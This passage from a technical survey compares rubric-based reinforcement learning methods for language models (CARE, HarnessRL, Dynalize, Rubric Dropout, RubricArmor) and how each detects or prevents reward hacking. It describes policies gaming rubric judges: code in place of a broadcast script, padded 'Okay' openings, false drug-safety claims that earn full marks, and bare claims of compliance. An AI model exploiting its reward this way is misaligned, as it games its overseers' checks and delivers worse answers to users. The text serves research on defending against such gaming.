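| DynamicRubric | For each new set of answers | Answers ranked in advance | Benchmark scores only |
| AMARIS | Every step by default | Records of past failures and edits | Benchmark scores only |
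| CARE | Every step | An answer by GPT-4.1 | Win rate during training; audit of detected exploits |
| HarnessRL | When it diagnoses a failing criterion | A trial on the current policy's answers | Reward compared with a reference judge |
| Dynalize | Up to once every five steps | The reward model's score | Benchmark during training; frequency of exploits |

DynamicRubric deals directly with the problem of misleading spread. Its rubric writer, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads the policy's answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria for them. A frozen judge applies the criteria. Training alternates between the writer and the policy. Part of the writer's reward is

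$$D = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p_m (1-p_m)}{\sum_m w_m},$$

where *w*<sub>m</sub> is a criterion's weight and *p*<sub>m</sub> is the share of answers that meet it. A criterion that four of eight answers meet contributes 0.25 per unit of weight, one that seven meet contributes 0.11, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing. Reversing every verdict leaves *D* unchanged, so a writer trained on *D* alone could earn a high reward for superficial criteria or even backwards ones.

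The second part of the reward favors criteria that score better answers higher. The judge also applies the new criteria to seven other answers to the same prompt, which the writer doesn't see and whose ranking is already known. The writer earns more when the scores reproduce that ranking. Removing this part lowered the writer's average accuracy on six preference benchmarks only from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing *D* lowered it to 52.7%. Superficial criteria therefore did less harm than the argument suggests, at least on fixed test sets.

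A policy trained with DynamicRubric scored 67.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5 for one trained on fixed rubrics from a much larger model. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer helped the policy more than the old one did on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. WeChat now uses a model trained this way for its search answers, and reports that people search more and stay longer. None of these results measures gaming, and longer answers might also explain why people stay longer.

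### Following one exploit through CARE

CARE first has GPT-4.1 write a reference answer for each prompt with the rubric in view. Two other models check these answers, and the researchers keep only the prompts whose answers both models accept. At every training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference answer. If the policy met a criterion by exploiting it, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the exploit. Any answer that breaks such a rule gets zero reward. If the judge finds no exploit, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a stricter criterion.

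In one case from the paper, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The judge compared the code with the reference answer, which was a broadcast, and added a rule that the script must be a broadcast and not a program.

To see how the rule affects training, suppose the rubric has three more criteria: naming both teams, describing the winning goal and giving the final score. In this made-up group, B is a program that prints all three facts. The others are broadcast scripts, but A and D leave out the final score, and C leaves out both the score and the goal.

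| Answer | Old reward | Advantage | New rule, averaged in | Advantage | New rule, with zero reward for breaking it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.58 | 0.80 | +0.76 |
| B (program) | 1.00 | +1.41 | 0.80 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.68 |
| C | 0.50 | −1.41 | 0.60 | −1.73 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.58 | 0.80 | +0.76 |

If the rule counts as just another criterion, the program still ties for the best score because it makes up the lost point elsewhere. If breaking the rule sets the reward to zero, the program gets the lowest score in the group. This fits Li and colleagues' results for a version of CARE that only repairs exploits, which scored 82.9 on InFoBench with zero rewards and 80.8 when it averaged the new rules in. Zero rewards also make mistakes more harmful, since one badly written rule would take away the reward for good answers.

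Li and colleagues explain that a revised rubric takes effect only when training next reaches the same prompt, about 94 steps later. Their runs lasted 300 steps, so most prompts came up only about three times. The revision also applies only to that prompt, so the policy can keep exploiting the same gap in other rubrics.

### Where researchers measured gaming

Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to judge how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Base peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding fixed criteria against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47%. With only the stricter criteria, the win rate peaked around step 200, and with only the repairs, it stayed stable but lower.

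This is good evidence that CARE delays over-optimisation, though the comparison may favour it somewhat because GPT-4.1's answers guided the rubric changes and GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers that the policy had to beat. CARE also did better than fixed rubrics on other benchmarks, scoring 10.7 compared with 2.0 on Arena-Hard 2.0. In the same experiments, Online Rubrics Elicitation scored 3.2 on Arena-Hard 2.0 but did worse than fixed rubrics on InFoBench.

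HarnessRL offers the most direct measurement. It changes the rubric when a criterion seems to reward something other than quality, gives hints when the policy can't meet a criterion, and samples a prompt less often once the policy has mastered it. The table compares the reward with the reference judge at the end of training. Wang and colleagues ran AMARIS themselves for this comparison.

| Pairs of answers | Fixed rubric | AMARIS | HarnessRL |
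|---|---|---|---|
| Reward differs without matching the reference order | 34.0% | 29.7% | 27.2% |
| Tied at a low reward | 12.0% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Tied at a high reward | 15.6% | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Reward matches the reference order | 38.4% | 44.0% | 48.9% |

HarnessRL improves the reward but doesn't make it reliable. When its reward scored one answer higher than another, the reference judge didn't do the same in 36% of cases, down from 47% with a fixed rubric. The reference judge is also imperfect, although its rankings agreed with those of two human annotators almost as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

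Dynalize has the most detailed record of individual exploits. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large open model, reads 32 recent answers and looks for bad habits among those that the reward model favours. It can add one penalty each time. A smaller judge then checks every answer, and the reward becomes

$$R = R_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered}).$$

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for mental health counselling. With the reward model alone, its score on MindEval, a benchmark of such conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 with the reward model alone and from 62.1 to 60.5 with Dynalize. The penalties reduced the decline but did not entirely prevent it.

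Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story from the creative-writing policy eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. By the end, over 90% of the counselling policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had found in its own run. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The judge that enforced the penalties also counted the habits, so the difference may be overstated.

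The researchers also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it on about 15,000 pairs of answers that showed these habits. The policy gamed the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. A length penalty can similarly shift a policy towards another bias.

### Criteria that arrive too late

Dynalize can't penalise a habit before the policy shows it. Until a penalty covered them, the "Okay" openings became more common at the same rate as without Dynalize. Small samples add to the delay. Dynalize samples two answers from each of 16 groups and requires evidence from at least two groups. If a habit appears at random in 1% of answers, only about 4% of samples meet this requirement, compared with about 84% if it appears in 10% of answers.

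A long delay can also make a penalty useless. If every story written for a prompt contains "galactic", a penalty on the word leaves the stories' advantages unchanged. If 99% of stories contain the word and each prompt gets a group of 16, every story in about 85% of groups would contain it, assuming that the exceptions occur at random. Only the remaining groups would give the policy a signal to drop the word.

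### Shared blind spots

A rubric writer can fix only the faults it detects. If it is the same model as the judge, or a similar one, it may mistake an exploit for a strength. For example, a model that scores invented citations highly might write a new criterion that rewards them. HarnessRL uses a single Gemma model to score answers, diagnose problems and rewrite criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a rival method, RLCER, in which the policy and the rubric writer share the same weights.

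CARE provides the best evidence that an outside reference helps. When its judge was given GPT-4.1's answer, stronger models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about exploits, and people agreed with 99.1%. Without that answer, the figures fell to 65.3% and 67.1%. Bad repairs can be worse than none, since a version that repaired exploits without reference answers scored 77.4 on InFoBench, compared with 81.2 for a fixed rubric.

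Human annotators agreed with 86% of HarnessRL's diagnoses that a criterion was rewarding the wrong thing, and judged that 82.5% of its accepted edits addressed the diagnosed problem. These checks covered only problems that the system detected, so they don't measure how many it missed.

Shao and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-8B, the model they were training, as both judge and rubric writer. After 1,000 steps the policy averaged 58.3, compared to 59.6 with the GPT models. The method therefore doesn't need a stronger model to improve benchmark scores, but those scores don't measure whether the policy found more exploits.

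GLM 5.2 wrote Dynalize's penalties and also graded the main MindEval results, so its grading might have favoured answers without the habits it had penalised. When Kimi K3 repeated the grading, the final Dynalize policy scored 4.06 and the policy without penalties scored 3.54, so the advantage doesn't depend on GLM being the grader.

### Unstable rubrics

Frequent edits can undo one another, as when a rubric writer tightens a criterion, sees scores fall, and loosens it again. To prevent this, AMARIS stores its analyses of past answers and its earlier edits. Before each change, it retrieves recent summaries and older records of similar problems. It can then correct a fault, raise the standard once the policy reliably meets a criterion, or leave the rubric alone. With one rubric shared by all prompts, adding this memory raised the HealthBench score from 33.8 to 35.6 and GPQA-Diamond accuracy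 from 39.2% to 41.1%.

Wang and colleagues found that late in training, 22.3% of rubric edits undid a recent edit to the same criterion when HarnessRL ran without its memory or its test of each change, compared with 1.6% when it had both. The policy trained without them scored 44.1 on outside benchmarks, about the same as one trained on a fixed rubric (43.9), while the policy trained with the full HarnessRL scored 49.8.

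An edit meant to fix a criterion that rewards the wrong thing must lower the average score of the current answers by a moderate amount, and the rewritten criteria must still separate those answers. But an edit that removes deserved points could pass this test as easily as one that removes false credit.

Changing the rubric during training also makes the reward hard to interpret. For one prompt about filter paper, the average reward under HarnessRL fell from 100 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 because the rubric had become stricter, while the reference judge's score rose from 58.1 to 61.0. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought the policy was getting much worse.

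Developers may not need to keep changing the rubric in every run. AMARIS took the rubric from the end of a run, froze it and trained a new policy on it from the start. This policy scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41.2% for the changing rubric and 38.9% for the original one. On HealthBench, the frozen and changing rubrics tied at 35.5. Most of the benefit came from better criteria, which a developer could reuse. But these are benchmark scores, and a frozen rubric can't respond to a new exploit.

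### The cost of each refresh

*EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer and a policy against each other, compares how many calls different methods make to an outside model at each step. With 32 answers per step, a fixed rubric takes 32 calls, Online Rubrics Elicitation takes 40, and EvoRubrics takes about 80.

AMARIS writes an analysis of every answer and uses about 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. Waiting for each rubric update nearly doubled the training time. Running the updates in the background added only about 5% to the training time, with almost no loss in benchmark scores, but it didn't reduce computation.

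HarnessRL takes about 1.6 times as long per step as training on a fixed rubric, but it reached its best score on outside benchmarks after 250 steps instead of 475, so getting there took 17.5 hours on a 128-GPU cluster instead of 20.4. Refreshing the rubric can therefore save time overall if it lets the developer stop training sooner.

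## Leaving out criteria at random and repairing rubrics before training

A rubric that changes in response to the policy can correct a bad behavior only after the policy has started to show it. Two other remedies don't involve watching the policy. One keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step, so no criterion counts toward the reward every time. The other uses language models to attack the rubric and repair it before training starts.

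### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues, at Scale AI, call the first remedy Rubric Dropout. Their medical and science rubrics average 27 to 30 criteria. At each step the method drops a fraction *f* of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

As before, *w*<sub>k</sub> is a criterion's weight and *g*<sub>k</sub> is the judge's verdict on it. The new term *m*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the step keeps the criterion and 0 otherwise, and together these values form the mask. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

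All answers to a prompt share one mask, and the next step draws a new one. If each answer had its own mask, identical answers could get different scores. For example, two identical answers might give a drug's dose but leave out its side effects. If the first answer's mask dropped the criterion on side effects and the second's dropped the criterion on the dose, the first would score higher, and GRPO would reinforce it and discourage the second. Sharing the mask also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards.

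### What random omission changes

Let *d*<sub>k</sub> be an answer's verdict on criterion *k* minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and ignoring the shared denominator, the answer's advantage is *u* = Σ *m*<sub>k</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub>*d*<sub>k</sub>. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, then

$$\text{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, d_k^2,$$

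where *u*<sub>full</sub> is the advantage under the whole rubric. On average, dropout shrinks every answer's advantage by the same factor, which standardisation would remove. Only the noise differs between answers.

In a made-up example, answers X and Y each lead their group's average by 4 points. X's lead comes entirely from one criterion, and Y's comes from four criteria that contribute 1 point each. If each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, both leads average 2 points, but X's lead is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, while Y's is 0 only one time in 16.

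Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Dividing by the standard deviation, which their formula leaves out, makes this more plausible. If X and Y are in different groups and the rest of each group is tied, a lead of any size produces the same standardised advantage. With dropout, X gets that advantage half the time and Y gets it 15 times out of 16. Dropout would therefore halve the push towards a single-criterion trick but barely weaken the push towards a broad improvement. It would also halve the push away from a dangerous error that only one criterion penalises.

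### Dropping near-duplicates together

Long rubrics often contain redundant criteria. One of the medical rubrics covers nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, and three of its 16 criteria are different wordings of the same point, that the injury becomes rare after about age five. Independent 50% dropout removes all three with a probability of only 0.5³ = 0.125. Otherwise, at least one of them still rewards the same content.

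Block Dropout groups such criteria before training by comparing their wording, then keeps or drops each group as a unit, so the repeated requirement now disappears with a probability of 0.5. This raised the reference judge's late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout, across three model sizes and both subjects. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is doubtful. That was the only setting in which the researchers ran each method twice, and Block Dropout scored lower in the earlier pair of runs, at 25.1 against 26.2.

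### How much dropout helps

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The table gives reference scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, after gaming had begun.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
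|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With 50% dropout, the largest policy's score rose by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science (calculated before rounding), but the smallest policy's score in medicine did not improve. When 60% of the criteria were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 0.5 points lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

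The medical gains could be chance. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminates the gain. The science gain at 8 billion parameters is more than twice the difference between those two runs. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) provides independent support for dropout, having tested rates of 30% and 50% on Qwen3-4B with a different training judge. Late scores rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks covering chat, science and medicine, and all eight comparisons favoured dropout.

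Dropout slows gaming but doesn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score in science still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Late in the dropout run, false credits (criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected) made up 29.5% of all criteria, versus 37.3% without dropout.

The peaks hardly moved in medicine (31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it) and rose from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. A developer who trained without dropout in science and stopped at the peak would have a policy about ten points better than the late average with dropout. So dropout mainly helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training. Finding the peak requires a reference judge or a substitute, such as the self-internalisation gap.

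### Reweighting criteria instead

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, take nearly the opposite approach. They found that about half of all criteria give a policy no training signal at the start of training, because either every answer to the prompt meets them or none does. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight to criteria on which the answers differ. In their own tests, it outperformed other ways of combining criteria in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

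Yang, Tyagi and colleagues tried POW3R on their medical task. Its peak matched ordinary training, but its average late in training was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training and 30.1 for 50% dropout. It also had the highest rate of false credit. They suggest that when only some answers use a trick, it creates the kind of differences between answers that POW3R gives extra weight. That is plausible, but the evidence is one run with a simplified version of POW3R, and the 1.2-point shortfall against ordinary training is smaller than the gap between their two runs with identical setups.

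Changing the weights can also help. Xia and colleagues sort criteria into dimensions such as factual reliability and communication style, compute a separate advantage for each dimension, and average the advantages with equal weight. A policy then can't make up for poor communication by meeting dozens of factual criteria. Their method beat the better dropout setting by 1.4 to 4.8 points on the chat and science benchmarks and roughly matched it in medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

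### RubricArmor

Dropout never changes the text of a bad criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from Rubric Dropout, tries to fix the text before any policy trains on it. Its system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt alone and simulates a policy that games that rubric.

Consider the made-up rubric about lisinopril and ibuprofen, which gave full marks to a page-long answer containing the false claim that the two drugs are safe if taken four hours apart. One round would go like this:

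1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the user badly, and it names the flaw. It might write the answer with the false claim.
2. A judge grades the answer on each criterion separately. The attack counts only if every criterion passes.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, checks that the flaw is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the flaw, such as a new criterion that the answer must not claim that spacing the doses makes them safe.
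5. The first judge grades the answer again, and it must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer model also checks that the change is justified and doesn't rule out good answers.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no accepted change. The attacker can read a record of earlier attempts.

The final test is rather weak, because the flawed answer only has to lose a point. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally, so after this repair the flawed answer would meet 5 of 6 criteria and score 0.83. The short, correct answer, which doesn't mention seeing a doctor or treatments other than drugs, would meet 4 of 6 and score 0.67, so GRPO would still reinforce the false claim.

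Two related methods deal with this more directly. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model also write an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and repairs the rubric unless the honest answer wins by at least 0.20. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", to each group of criteria, and an answer that fits the clause loses all credit for that group. With these clauses, adding a needless, risky test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points. After training, the score for getting the main medical decision right was 36.8 with the method and 26.0 without it, both far below the untrained model's score.

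### Does repair produce better rubrics?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested RubricArmor on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric gets full credit for a pair if the better answer scores higher, and half credit for a tie. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics for every method except the trained generators, and GPT-4.1-mini applied all the rubrics.

| Source of the rubric | Average accuracy |
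|---|---|
| Three small models trained to write rubrics | 63.9–68.5% |
| A single request to the language model | 70.1% |
| Two methods that turn the prompt into a checklist | 71.0% and 73.0% |
| Two methods that refine the criteria step by step | 72.1% and 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, with flaws described but no answer written | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, with answers that have no deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
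| RubricArmor in full | 77.1% |

The strongest competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. Two reduced versions of RubricArmor, which omit the attack, helped only a little, which shows that the attack matters. One asks a model to criticise its own rubric, and the other revises the rubric after reading an ordinary answer that passed it. The full version added few criteria (on one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria), so most of the improvement must come from better wording.

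The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, they beat the next-best rubrics by 1.5, 1.3 and 0.3 points for the three policies. They also produced the highest average scores on HealthBench-Hard, although few of the training requests were probably medical.

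This is only indirect evidence about gaming. Nobody tracked a reference judge during these runs, and GPT-4.1, which graded the main benchmarks, is closely related to the training judge. The runs were also short, with about 47 updates per policy from three passes through the data at 128 prompts per batch. In the medical run without dropout, the reference score kept rising until about step 240, so training on RubricArmor's rubrics may have ended before much gaming developed.

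Dai and colleagues provide a more direct check. After a first repair, their attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. They count an exploit whenever the honest answer fails to win by 0.20, which means many of these were near-ties. In the repairs they adopted, the attacker's average lead over the honest answer shrank from 0.43 to 0.01. But they adopted a repair only if it reduced the lead, so the average across all attempts would look worse. Adding the attacker to a system that already revised its tasks and rubrics raised the score on a benchmark of clinicians' requests from 50.6 to 53.3.

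### Cost and reach

Rubric Dropout adds almost no computation, and Block Dropout adds only a comparison of the criteria's wording. RubricArmor takes much more. For a rubric with five criteria, a round with a successful attack and repair takes at least 14 model calls, so seven such rounds take about 100 calls per prompt. Grading eight answers on five criteria in each of three passes takes 120 calls, so preparing a rubric can take nearly as many calls as using it in a short run. But the process stops early for more than half of the prompts, and a developer can reuse the repaired rubric.

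The two methods also work against different exploits. Dropout can weaken a trick that depends on one loosely worded criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the higher rubric score lost a comparison made without the rubric. In a third of them, the higher-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion covered. Loose wording accounted for another 29%, and in 14% the rubric was wrong or out of date.

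RubricArmor can add a missing criterion only if its models identify the flaw and rate it as serious. The same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a false claim that it classifies as true will probably survive every round. Qin and colleagues more than doubled the number of exploits found by changing only the checking model, which suggests that the choice of quality judge matters a lot. Padding may also go uncorrected because it is rarely a substantial failure. The attack prompt in *Rubricon* (2026) would work better for finding padding, since it calls for an answer that is as poor as possible in every way the rubric doesn't test, including organisation and clarity.

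Neither method can correct a judge that is biased on every criterion. Suppose a judge gives credit whenever an answer claims to have met the criterion, as the judge in *OPD Before RL* often did. It would then give the same false credit on any random half of the rubric as on the whole. RubricArmor's attacker might discover the trick, but the judge would accept the claim however the criterion was reworded. No repair would pass the final test, so the rubric would stay as it was. Fixing the problem would require changing the judge's instructions. RubricArmor's judge is instructed to grade the actual answer and not its claims of compliance, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of this instruction.

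Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as complementary to dropout, but they didn't test the two together. The combination might add little, because dropout always keeps three criteria and so can remove only one or two from a repaired rubric with four or five.
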